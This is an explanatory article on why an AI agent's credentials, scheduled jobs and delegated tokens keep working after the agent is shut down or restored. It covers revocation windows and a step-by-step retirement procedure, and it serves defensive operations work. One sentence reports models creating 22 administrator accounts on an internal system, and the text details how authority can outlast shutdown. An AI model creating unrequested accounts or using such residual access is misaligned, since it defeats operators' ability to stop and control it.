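# Credentials that still work after an AI system has been shut down or restored

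## What an AI agent's credentials are and why stopping it does not cancel them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems, such as looking up a customer, sending an email or paying a refund. Those systems often belong to other companies, and they let the agent in because it presents a credential. A credential is anything a system presents to prove its identity or what it is allowed to do, such as an API key (a secret string that a provider gives its customer), a token or a certificate. The issuer is the system that creates a credential and can cancel it.

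Stopping an agent halts its program but does not change the credential issuer's records, which are kept elsewhere. The issuer treats the credentials as valid until someone tells it otherwise. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) list things that can outlast the process that began a task, including delegated credentials, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations with outside providers. They call each of these a carrier because it can carry the agent's authority onward. Residual authority is the remaining ability to cause effects (changes in outside systems, such as a payment or a deleted file) under permission that should have ended.

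### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack permission for a particular request. They add that a model's own decision to call a tool does not authorise the proposed action, which another component has to check.

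*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, describes the check as the service deciding whether an agent may take a given action, on behalf of a given person or organisation, at a given time. In an ordinary deployment, the service decides this from the credential and its own rules. It cannot see whether the agent is still running, so a request that arrives a minute after the shutdown looks the same as one that arrived a minute before. A stopped agent normally sends no requests, so the risk comes from anything else that has a copy of the credential or works in the agent's name.

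### The kinds of credential

The simplest kind is the static API key, which the provider issues and its service checks on each request. Google has two types for Gemini, its family of language models. A standard key identifies only a project, for billing and quotas, and not the caller. An authorisation key belongs to a service account, and Google handles each request under that account's identity. Google's developer console now creates only authorisation keys, and Google set September 2026 as the date when the Gemini service would start rejecting standard keys.

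OAuth is the common standard for using tokens to give an application limited access to a service without sharing the owner's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles: the resource owner, who can grant access; the client, which here is the agent; the authorisation server, which issues tokens; and the resource server, which holds the data.

1. The client shows the authorisation server evidence of the owner's approval.
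2. The authorisation server authenticates the client and returns an access token, a credential that a service accepts as permission for certain actions. It may add a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.
3. The client presents the access token to the resource server, which validates it and answers the request.
4. When the access token expires, the client sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token.

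The refresh token never goes to the resource server, so different systems may check the two tokens. According to Hardt, an access token may be a reference that the resource server looks up, or it may contain the permission itself under a digital signature. The form affects how soon a revocation takes effect.

A cloud role session works similarly. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a role is an identity with permissions but no password or permanent key of its own, according to AWS's *IAM roles*. A program allowed to assume the role receives temporary credentials for one session. Amazon's Security Token Service issues them, and the AWS services that the program calls check them. Expiry ends the session but does not stop the program from opening another. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, a user can request new credentials, even before the old ones expire, as long as the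 user still has permission to do so.

Many of these credentials are attached to a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The organisation's identity directory usually creates this account. An operator may own service identities without having set any up by hand. For example, Microsoft says that Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, automatically creates and manages one for every agent.

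Most of these credentials are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. In their companion document to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token as one that every holder can use equally, without proving control of a cryptographic key. API keys have the same property, and Surapani and colleagues note that the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program with the same key. AWS's temporary credentials differ in that the program signs its requests with them, but any program with a full copy can sign too. When a shop gives such credentials to a virtual server, AWS states that every application on that server can use them. Some tokens do require proof of a separate key, so a copy of the token alone is useless, but an agent that kept the key beside the token would lose that protection if someone copied both.

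### The refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. At 12:00 an operator ends its process and does nothing else for the moment. During the morning, the agent had acquired the following:

| What the agent held or set up | Terms | Issuer | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google API key for its language model | Authorisation key, tied to a service account | Google | Google's Gemini service |
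| Access token for customer records | Issued at 11:40 for 60 minutes | Authorisation server of the records system | Customer-records service |
| Refresh token for customer records | Issued with the access token | Authorisation server of the records system | The same authorisation server |
| Cloud role session for order files | Issued at 09:00 for 12 hours | AWS Security Token Service | The AWS services that hold the files |
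| Nightly job that pays approved refunds | Runs at 02:00 under a service identity | The shop's identity directory, for the job's credentials | Payment service |
| Token delegated to a sub-agent | Held by the sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work | Authorisation server of the records system | Customer-records service |

The nightly job is a carrier, not a credential. It doesn't need a copy of anything the refund agent held, because the scheduler starts it and the service identity provides its access. The shop chose the 12-hour session. AWS role sessions last one hour by default and can last 12 only if the role's settings allow it.

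### What each kind of shutdown ends

People use "shutting down" for at least five acts, and the operator at 12:00 has performed one of them.

Cancelling a task is a request to the software around the agent to abandon one piece of work. Two widely used protocols offer it: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Zhu and Wang observe that cancellation is cooperative in both. The receiving side tries to stop, and its acknowledgement proves only that it accepted or attempted the request. A system can often discard a task that is still a proposal, but a running task may already have delegated credentials, and one that is nearly complete may finish before the cancellation takes effect. The agent keeps running and keeps every credential it has. In two runs of Zhu and Wang's test suite that relied on cancellation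 alone, an effect that the agent had scheduled earlier was still accepted. The suite involved no real outside provider, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

Ending the process stops the program and erases whatever it held only in memory. If the refund agent kept its access token only there, that copy is gone, but the records service would still accept any other copy. Keys in files or in a secret store survive, as do the scheduled job and the sub-agent, if it runs as a separate process.

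Deleting the agent from a dashboard is harder to interpret, because the effect varies by product. In Copilot Studio, deletion releases the agent's identity, while an abandoned draft keeps its identity until someone deletes the draft, according to a blog post by Simform, a software consultancy, which is weaker evidence than product documentation. In Entra, Microsoft's identity directory, administrators cannot delete agent identities from the admin centre and must use a programming interface or PowerShell commands, according to Microsoft. Deleting only the "principal", the object that signs in, leaves the underlying app registration in place. One vendor's dashboard also does not normally cancel another vendor's keys, so if the shop removes the refund agent from its agent platform, the agent's Google key still works.

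Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before it expires. It is the first of these acts directed at the issuer. It ends the credential that the operator names, after a delay that depends on the kind of credential, but the identity can still obtain another. To revoke an AWS role's sessions, for example, the operator attaches a rule that denies every request signed with temporary credentials created before a given time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, valid users must then acquire credentials for a new session to keep working. A program that may still assume the role can do the same. For credentials that an attacker has obtained, AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* therefore also requires a change to the permissions of the user or role. Similarly, if the operator revokes the refund agent's access token and the issuer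 leaves the refresh token alone, whoever holds the refresh token can fetch a replacement.

Deprovisioning removes an agent's service identity, along with all its grants and permissions. South argues that revoking a retired agent's current credentials is not enough, and that its identity must also be deleted from every connected system. The proposed method is a delete command in SCIM, the standard that companies use to create and remove accounts across many applications. The SCIM extension for agents was still an experimental draft in 2025.

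The white paper says such a deletion should irrevocably purge the agent and its entitlements, but Entra does not do this at first. When an administrator deletes a "blueprint", the parent object of a group of agent identities, a background task later removes the child identities. Microsoft warns that hours or days may pass before the task runs. The deleted objects can be restored for 30 days. For a temporary stop, Microsoft recommends disabling the identity, which blocks authentication and keeps the objects. Surapani and colleagues also want to keep revocation separate from deletion, but their reason is that an agent that passes through "suspended" and "retired" states leaves a record for auditors.

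Even deprovisioning an identity cuts off only the access that depends on it. If the shop removes the identity behind the nightly job, the job should fail the next time it tries to authenticate, but the sub-agent's token and the Google key are unaffected because they belong to other accounts.

Several partial measures together may still not stop a task completely. Zhu and Wang describe a task that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator is then told, correctly, that the cancellation succeeded, the token that began the task was revoked and the process exited. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a finished transaction, because the queue had already accepted the message. Deleting the worker would be a poor remedy if it also serves someone else under separate permission, because that person's legitimate work would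 stop too.

### What each kind of restoration brings back

"Restoration" is an equally imprecise term. Rewinding a session returns the agent's conversation, and sometimes its files, to an earlier point. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and lets the user restore the conversation, the code or both. The checkpoint covers edits made with the agent's own editing tools. According to Anthropic, it omits files changed by shell commands, most edits by sub-agents and most changes from outside the session. An issuer's records and a scheduler's entries are also outside the session. If the refund agent had created its nightly job at 11:50 and the operator rewound the conversation to 11:45, the agent would lose its record of the job, but the job would still run.

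Restoring a backup puts back an earlier copy of a disk or database, along with any credentials stored there. Operators can easily back up credentials by accident. Google recommends environment variables for API keys, and its instructions for Linux and macOS place the key in a shell configuration file. AWS notes that its command-line tool caches session credentials until they expire. A backup of a machine set up this way would contain both, even if the operator later wiped them from the live disk. Restored credentials work only if the issuer still accepts them, and restoring a backup of the issuer's own database may undo revocations.

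Redeploying an earlier version replaces the current code and configuration with an older release. Customer data usually stays as it is, but the older release may sign in under a different identity. The rollback strategies in Microsoft's guidance on moving existing agents to the newer Entra identities include reverting the code to the old app registration and keeping the legacy agent active until its replacement has passed validation. Both require that the old identity can still sign in, so an operator who later stops the new agent has two identities to deal with.

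## How long each kind of credential works after revocation

Revoking a credential changes a record at the issuer. The services that accept the credential are separate systems, and each keeps accepting it until it receives the updated status or the credential expires. The revocation window is the time from revocation until the last service stops accepting the credential. It can last from a few seconds to many hours, depending mostly on how the services check credentials.

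### Two ways to check a token

A service can check an access token locally if the token carries its own permission and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature. The service verifies the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock, without contacting anyone. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the service can't detect a revocation because revoking a token doesn't change its signature or expiry time.

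The other way is for the service to check the token with the issuer. The token may then be just a random string that points to a record at the authorisation server, and the service sends the string there when a client presents it. Because the issuer consults its current records, it can report the token as invalid as soon as someone has revoked it. Each check requires an extra network request, and the service depends on the issuer being reachable. To make fewer requests, a service can cache the answer, which means storing it and reusing it for a while.

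### Cancelling an OAuth token

OAuth has a standard request for cancelling a token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, describe how it works:

1. The client sends the token to a dedicated address at the authorisation server, along with its own credentials. It may add a hint about whether this is an access token or a refresh token.
2. The authorisation server authenticates the client and checks that the token belongs to it. If either check fails, the server refuses the request.
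3. The server invalidates the token and returns status code 200, the ordinary web code for success.

Servers that follow the standard must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel every access token based on the same grant (the owner's original approval). If the operator revokes only the access token, the server may cancel the refresh token too or leave it working.

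A 200 response is weak evidence that the operator has revoked the right token, because the server also returns 200 for an invalid one. The rationale is that the client could do nothing useful with an error and an invalid token is unusable anyway. An operator who submits a truncated copy of the token could therefore get the same response as one who submits the full token. A 503 response is more informative, because it means the client must assume that the token still exists. The client may then retry later.

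RFC 7009 also defines no message for notifying other services of a revocation. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that invalidation is immediate, but they concede that word of it may reach some servers later than others. For tokens that services check locally, they suggest either short lifetimes or a private exchange between the issuer and the service, for which no standard existed in 2013.

A shutdown can make a revocation request impossible, because the request must contain the token. If the refund agent kept its tokens only in memory, ending the process at 12:00 erased them. The operator would then have to cancel the grant through the authorisation server's own controls. RFC 7009 allows owners to revoke grants, and servers to invalidate tokens, without a request from the client.

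### Asking whether a token is active

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) standardised how a service checks a token with its issuer. The service authenticates itself to the authorisation server and sends the token. The reply has one required field, "active", which is true or false. "True" generally means that this server issued the token, the owner has not revoked it and it is within its validity period. The reply may also include the expiry time, the permissions and the client's name.

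The standard does not require services to check whether a token is still valid, and it allows those that do to cache the reply. Richer acknowledges that a revoked token can keep working while the reply is cached. Caching for less time shortens this period but increases traffic, and highly sensitive services can turn caching off. If the reply includes an expiry time, the service must not reuse the reply after that time. But the expiry time is optional and Richer sets no other maximum, so without one, whoever runs the service decides how long to cache the reply.

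A reply of "false" can also mislead. The server returns it for a revoked token, a token it does not recognise or a token that the requesting service is not allowed to check, and it should not reveal which of these applies. It may also give different services different answers about the same token. If an operator tests the refund agent's token from a system that is not allowed to check it, "false" does not show whether the customer-records service would still accept the token.

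An operator can't tell from a token's format how services check it, and has to find out what each service does. Introspection works for signed tokens as well as random strings, so one service may verify a signed token locally while another asks the issuer about the same token.

### Calculating the revocation window

Five quantities determine how long a token works at a given service after revocation:

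- *r* is the time of revocation.
- *x* is the token's expiry time.
- *s* is the clock tolerance, the extra time after expiry for which the service still accepts the token in case its clock and the issuer's disagree.
- *p* is the propagation delay, the longest time before all the issuer's machines report the new status.
- *c* is the time for which the service caches a status.

A service that checks locally stops accepting the token at *x + s*. After revocation, it therefore accepts the token for up to

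*x + s − r*

The token stops working at *x + s* whether or not an operator revokes it. Revoking it ten minutes sooner therefore lengthens the time it works after revocation by ten minutes.

For a service that relies on a cached status, the worst case is a question that reaches the issuer just before the new status does, at *r + p*. The service receives "active" and reuses that answer until *r + p + c*. The token may expire sooner, so the service accepts it for at most

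the smaller of *x + s − r* and *p + c*

The refund agent's access token, issued at 11:40 for 60 minutes, expires at 12:40. Suppose the operator revokes it at 12:05 and the customer-records service has a clock tolerance of one minute. If the service checks tokens locally, it accepts this one for another 36 minutes, until 12:41. If it caches token statuses for five minutes and the issuer's propagation delay is one minute, the limit is the smaller of 36 and 6 minutes, so access ends by 12:11. If the operator had waited until 12:38 to revoke the token, its expiry would have set the limit at three minutes with either kind of check.

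The token's revocation window is the longest window among the services that accept it. If the shop also had a loyalty-points service that accepted the same token and checked it locally, the window would be 36 minutes even if the records service checked every request with the issuer. These limits apply to new requests, and a service may still finish work it accepted earlier.

When an outage keeps a service from reaching the issuer, the limit for cached statuses holds only if the service rejects the token once its cached answer has run out. A service that keeps using the old answer could accept the token until the token expires, just like a service that checks locally.

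Operators often do not know when an agent last obtained a token. If tokens have a lifetime *L* and the agent always renews them at expiry, the time left at a random moment is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*. The average is therefore *L*/2, so a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average and an hour at most, plus any clock tolerance.

Agents that renew their tokens early leave more time on them, on average, when they are shut down. If an agent replaces each token when a time *e* remains, its newest token always has between *e* and its full lifetime *L* left, and the average is *(L + e)*/2. Renewing one-hour tokens ten minutes early raises the average from 30 to 35 minutes. These averages assume that the shutdown comes at a random moment, which may not be true. If an agent fetches a token at the start of each task and malfunctions almost immediately, a prompt shutdown leaves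 nearly the whole lifetime on the token.

Anyone holding a live refresh token can keep fetching new access tokens, so the expiry of a single access token doesn't end their access. They keep access until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, and the last access token they obtained can still work after that.

Suppose the operator revokes the refund agent's refresh token at 12:05. Because of the one-minute propagation delay, one of the issuer's machines might still exchange it for a new access token at 12:06. A records service that checks locally would accept the new token for its 60-minute lifetime plus one minute of tolerance, until 13:07. That is 26 minutes after the end of the only access token the shop knows about. In general, the latest end is the revocation time plus the propagation delay, the token's lifetime and the tolerance (*r + p + L + s*). An operator who has to revoke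 the tokens one at a time should therefore start with the refresh token.

### Cutting off cloud sessions

AWS's temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, although role sessions last at most 12 hours. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke these credentials once its token service has issued them. Elsewhere, AWS tells customers that they can revoke them, because AWS checks a credential's permissions each time someone uses it. The operator can therefore remove all of the caller's permissions, even though the credential still proves who the caller is.

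An operator can revoke a role's existing sessions by choosing "Revoke active sessions" for that role in AWS's console. AWS then attaches a rule to the role that denies access to those sessions and any that begin within about 30 seconds afterwards. Sessions that begin later are unaffected. According to AWS, the extra time catches sessions that begin while the rule is still spreading through its systems. AWS does not promise that every service will reject the old sessions within those 30 seconds.

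This method cuts off every session of the role at once. If the shop's stock-control program uses the same role as the refund agent, that program also loses access until it obtains a new session. AWS warns that users may lose unsaved work. AWS's security blog describes policies that cut off only a particular user's sessions. To use them on an agent, the shop would need a way to tell the agent's sessions from the others. The operator also needs permission to change the role's policies, which is worth arranging before an emergency.

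Customers cannot revoke sessions of a service-linked role, which is reserved for one of AWS's own services. For roles that come from IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-in product, the operator has to revoke the sessions there.

Google Cloud has a similar trade-off. Disabling a service account can stop access immediately but interrupts every program that uses the account, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026), a news report on a hosting company's advice after a security incident. On either platform, an operator can act faster if the agent has its own role or account, because nobody has to work out what else will fail.

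Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, is a partial exception to the rule that stopping a program does not cancel its credentials. It normally gives each pod (a group of containers that run together) a signed service account token that has an expiry time and is tied to that pod. Kubernetes's own servers reject the token soon after the pod is deleted, but an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time still accepts it until it expires. Ending the agent's process without deleting the pod does not cancel the token. Older installations may also have service account tokens with no expiry time, which work until an administrator deletes the stored token or the account.

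### Google API keys after deletion

If a static API key has no expiry date, how long it works after revocation depends only on propagation and caching. In the formula, *x* is infinite, so the limit is *p + c*. Customers usually cannot see *p* or *c*, but they can measure the total delay by deleting a key and continuing to use it until it fails.

Deleted Google API keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes in tests that Leon reports in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a 2026 post for the security company Aikido. The shortest time was nearly 8 minutes and the longest nearly 23, although according to Google's console a deleted key can no longer make requests. In each of ten trials over two days, Aikido created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

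Access faded unevenly after a key was deleted. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Leon attributes this to the deletion spreading gradually, so a request may reach a server that has received the update or one that has not. An intruder with a deleted key can therefore keep trying, and an operator cannot conclude from one rejected request that the key has stopped working.

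Aikido also ran five trials with virtual machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and South-East Asia, all using the same deleted key at the same time. The median success rate over the whole window was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. Leon could not determine the reason from outside Google's network, because a machine's location does not reveal which servers answer its requests.

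Ten trials are too few to establish a maximum, and Leon notes that an intruder who sent requests faster might find that a deleted key works for longer. He recommends assuming that deletion takes 30 minutes and watching for successful requests from the key during that time. Aikido sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but anyone with a Google account could repeat the procedure. The company also checked the behaviour again a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network problem.

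The delay depended on the type of credential. Keys for Google's Maps and BigQuery services behaved like the keys in the main test, but a newer type of Gemini key stopped working after about one minute and service account keys after about five seconds. Even a few seconds can matter, because an intruder who uses the old key to create new credentials no longer needs it. Leon cites work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys remained usable for about four seconds, which was long enough to do this.

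Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google's position to be that propagation delay is a known property of the system, not a security issue. Google's other credentials stop working much sooner at the same scale, which suggests that a delay of 16 or 23 minutes is avoidable, although some delay is normal in a large distributed system and RFC 7009 allows for it.

Google does not appear to have announced faster deletion since, but it has restricted which keys Gemini accepts. A user in the Google developer forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong* quotes a notice that Gemini would block unrestricted keys from 19 June. If Google also began rejecting all standard keys for Gemini in September, as planned, the long window no longer applies to Gemini, though it may still apply to standard keys for services such as Maps.

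### The refund agent's timeline

If the operator stops the agent at 12:00 and does nothing else, most of its access lasts well into the evening or has no fixed end. The Google key and the refresh token have no expiry date. In the second case below, the operator revokes both of the agent's OAuth tokens, deletes the Google key and revokes the cloud role's active sessions at 12:05. The clock tolerance, cache time and propagation delay are the same as before.

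| What the agent left behind | When access ends without revocation | When access ends with revocation at 12:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | No fixed end | About 12:06, if Leon's figure for newer Gemini keys applies |
| Access token for customer records | 12:41 | 12:41 if the service checks locally, or by 12:11 if it relies on a cached status |
| Refresh token for customer records | No fixed end | By 12:06 for the token itself, but an access token obtained with it at the last moment could work until 13:07 if the service checks locally |
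| Cloud role session for order files | 21:00 | Soon after 12:05, once AWS's rule has spread |
| Nightly job that pays approved refunds | No fixed end, with a run at 02:00 every night | Unchanged |
| Token delegated to the sub-agent | At its own expiry | Unchanged, unless the issuer cancels it along with the refund agent's grant |

The refund agent's Google key is an authorisation key. It is probably the newer type, which Aikido found kept working for about one minute after revocation, because Google's console now creates only that type. If it were an older standard key for another Google service, the operator should allow until 12:35 for it to stop working.

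Revocation makes the most difference to long-lived credentials. It shortens the cloud session by almost nine hours and ends access through the Google key, which might otherwise have lasted for years. An OAuth revocation request has no effect on an access token that the records service checks locally, though the operator could shorten that access by changing the service, for example by having it reject this client's tokens.

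### Switching an agent off and rotating its secrets

Okta, which sells identity management to companies, describes a "kill switch" for AI agents in a support article. An administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorisation server. This stops the agent from obtaining new tokens, but according to Okta, its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them.

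The kill switch therefore prevents anyone from using a refresh token to keep extending the agent's access, but it does not shorten the life of an existing access token. If the shop used Okta for its customer records and the operator completed all three steps at 12:05 without revoking anything, the refund agent's token would still work until 12:41. Any other programs that rely on the same authorisation server would also be unable to obtain tokens from it.

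Okta says the procedure does not start automatically, even after policy violations or unusual behaviour. It advises customers who need a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff. Automatic triggers were planned but not yet available when Okta published the undated article. Without them, the time a person takes to notice the problem and complete the three steps adds to the revocation window.

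Rotation, the replacement of one secret with another, can leave an even longer gap. It is usually meant to avoid interrupting a service, so the old secret may keep working while the operator installs the new one. According to Cloudflare's *Grace periods for service token rotation* (2026), administrators can keep both secrets valid for between one hour and 30 days, or revoke the old one immediately. If an operator responded to the refund agent's shutdown by rotating such a secret with the longest setting, the old one would remain usable for 30 days.

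### How the windows compare with the speed of an intrusion

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes intruders using AI agents to find and exploit exposed credentials. In one case, the agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching for a credential, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that this was a single observed case, not an average.

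Microsoft described another fast intrusion in December, in which the intruders were querying customer records seven minutes after their first detected activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*. An AI tool assisted with parts of the operation, but Microsoft did not establish that it ran without human direction. Help Net Security also cites an FBI alert in which some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

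The five minutes in the November case include the search for a credential. Someone who already has a copy of the refund agent's token can skip the search, so even the six-minute limit for a cached status may leave enough time to take data, and a 36-minute window leaves far more. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes that every leaked credential should be disabled, or in the process of being disabled, within 60 seconds of its discovery. In Aikido's tests, Google's service account keys stopped working in well under 60 seconds and the newer Gemini keys took about a minute, but the older API keys took nearly 8 minutes even in the fastest trial.

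The operator's delay in revoking credentials also adds to the time an intruder has. The refund agent stopped at 12:00 and the operator revoked its credentials at 12:05, so an intruder as fast as the one in November could have begun taking data in those five minutes.

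## Finding and revoking every credential when an agent is retired or stopped in an emergency

The operator could revoke the refund agent's credentials at 12:05 because the shop knew which ones the agent held. Many organisations do not even know which agents they have. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* reports that 82% of enterprises surveyed had agents they did not know about. The release lists a publicist for Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' access and so had an interest in the result.

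### Why operators miss credentials

Often nobody has kept a list of an agent's credentials, and the agent's code is not a reliable replacement for one. Removing an ordinary web feature's code removes nearly all of the feature, but an agent also depends on app registrations, service accounts, database roles and alerts in other systems. tianpan.co's *Credentials Residue*, a post on a personal blog, estimates without giving data that deleting an agent's code removes about a fifth of what the agent created. The post says the rest is hard to find because agents and developers create many of these resources while the agent is running, such as when it first needs a search index, so the files that describe a planned deployment don't mention them.

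Sometimes the operator knows about a key but cannot safely revoke it because other programs use it too. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece by an author at the compliance software company Sprinto, gives the example of a token that an agent shares with two other automations. Nobody can tell which of its permissions belong to the agent and which to the automations still running.

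A key may sit in configuration files, logs, the agent's saved memory and old versions of code, where it stays even after a developer removes it from the current version. Revoking the key at the issuer disables every copy, but deleting one copy leaves the key valid. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, found 24,008 different secrets in exposed MCP configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* reports Token Security's finding that 51% of agents' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials, meaning ones written directly into code or settings.

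The person who set up the agent may also have left. In an example from tianpan.co, an auditor asks why an unfamiliar app can still read a company's Google Workspace files six months after the company retired an agent. Searches of the code find nothing, but a former product manager eventually remembers that the app belonged to a discontinued meeting summariser.

An agent with broad enough permissions can create credentials that no person asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on an internal system. A list of everything staff had granted to those models would not have included these accounts.

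### Evidence on credentials left active

Much of the numerical evidence comes from GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which counts credentials found in public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a code-hosting site. It reports 28,649,024 new ones in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The total rose because there was more code. According to AppSec Santa's *Secrets Sprawl Statistics*, public commits grew by 43% to about 1.94 billion, so the number of credentials per 100 commits fell from 1.58 to 1.48. GitGuardian's total includes credentials for all kinds of software and does not show how many belonged to agents.

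GitGuardian's retests, which are more relevant to revocation, found that nearly 70% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025. Just over 64% still worked in January 2026, so fewer than one in ten of those working in 2025 stopped working over the following year. Among credentials exposed more recently, GitGuardian reports that 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 still worked.

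These percentages cover only credentials that GitGuardian could test. According to GitGuardian, providers offer no validity check for about 46% of critical secrets, and the survival rate of those secrets could be higher or lower. The credentials in the sample were also all published by mistake. Their owners had a strong reason to revoke them, which suggests that unpublished credentials survive even longer. But organisations that publish keys by accident may be worse than average at managing them.

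GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of causing an outage. Replacing a credential can require changes to code, deployment systems and shared settings, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*. The fear has some basis. In *AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, a survey of 1,000 people by the password-management company 1Password, 38% said their company had experienced disruption or delays because of credential problems, such as expired or revoked credentials. In the same survey, 34% reported credentials that nobody had rotated or that had stayed active longer than intended.

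OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks improper offboarding first among ten risks for non-human identities, its term for service identities and their credentials. Long-lived secrets rank seventh, and the reuse of one identity by several programs ranks ninth. According to easy4hub's *Do We Really Need OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), a personal blog post, the criteria are how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness, how much damage it can do, how common it is and how hard it is to detect. First place therefore does not mean that improper offboarding causes the most breaches. The list covers all software and is meant to raise awareness and help organisations set priorities, according to Resilient Cyber's newsletter *OWASP NHI Top 10*.

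Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* found that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used, although their credentials were still live. It defines these as chat assistants to which users have granted access to an organisation's systems and data, and puts them at 49.8% of all chatbots. If both percentages describe the same set of chatbots, about a third of all chatbots were unused but still had access. Token Security is a vendor that benefits from a high figure. The figure also covers only agents that nobody ever used, so it does not measure how often companies forget to revoke credentials when they retire a working agent.

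### Making a list of the agent's credentials

An operator can find more of an agent's credentials by checking each issuer's records than by searching the agent's code. The categories below are based on tianpan.co's inventory, with schedulers added.

| Where to look | What to list | What the shop would find |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation servers and identity directory | App registrations, refresh tokens, service identities and group memberships | The agent's tokens for customer records, the sub-agent's token and the nightly job's service identity |
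| Cloud platforms | Roles, keys and settings that trust identities from another cloud | The 12-hour role session and the permission to open another |
| Model providers and tool registries | API keys, projects and a token for each tool | The Google key and its service account |
| Databases and file storage | Roles and access rules that name the agent | The rule that lets the agent's role read order files |
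| Schedulers and queues | Jobs, timers and subscriptions | The nightly refund job |

A sub-agent's token appears in the list of credentials only if the authorisation server records who delegated it. Logs can reveal credentials that nobody listed. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity. That could miss a key that the agent uses only for quarterly accounts, so the review should cover at least one full cycle of the agent's least frequent regular task.

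Finding everything to revoke is much easier if the operator labels each resource with the agent's identifier when creating it, because the operator can then search for the label. The search misses unlabelled resources, so agents that predate the practice still need a manual investigation. tianpan.co therefore recommends that the scripts that create resources require the label.

The list also needs to exist before an emergency. Saul (2026), in the Amazon Web Services slides *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, tells organisations to catalogue each AI system's roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens in advance. Saul also recommends deciding beforehand what staff can isolate without breaking other services.

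### Retiring an agent step by step

In a planned retirement the operator has time to protect other programs, so the work can begin with dependencies and end with deletion.

1. Name one person who is responsible for the retirement, and stop the agent from taking new tasks or creating new resources.
2. Make the list above. Record the issuer, the permissions and every known user of each credential.
3. Find the agent's unfinished and scheduled work, then cancel it or give it to someone else. In the refund agent's case, the shop has to decide who will pay refunds that the agent has already approved.
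4. Replace any credential that other programs share with the agent.
5. Revoke the agent's refresh tokens and static keys at their issuers, followed by its access tokens and cloud sessions.
6. Remove the app registration, roles, group memberships and trust settings. If a Google Cloud project trusts tokens from Microsoft's Entra, for example, that setting remains in Google Cloud after the Entra side has gone.
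7. Disable the service identity and watch for failures. Delete it once the waiting period is over.
8. Delete leftover copies of the credentials from files, logs and saved memory.
9. Record what was removed, what remains and why, and who approved it.

Bourgault recommends deactivating an agent without fully removing it so that the company can bring it back quickly, while South wants retired identities deleted everywhere. The waiting period in step 7 accommodates both. Disabling the identity first cuts off the agent's access but lets the operator reverse a mistake. The wait can also reveal dependencies that the list missed, for example when a monthly report fails. The prompts and settings that Bourgault wants to archive can be kept for longer, as long as the archive contains no working keys.

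Help Net Security's retirement record includes when the operator disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something is still using the agent's access. This comparison works only for activity logged under the agent's own identity. If three programs share a key, their log entries look alike, so the retirement record can't show whether the agent was responsible.

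### Replacing a shared key

Suppose the shop had also given the refund agent's Google key to a program that writes product descriptions. Revoking the key would stop both. Keeping it would leave any copy held by the agent's software usable. The shop can separate them as follows:

1. Search settings, deployment systems and request logs for every program that uses the key.
2. Create a new service account and key for each program that will continue, with only the permissions it needs. Do not give any of the new keys to the retiring agent.
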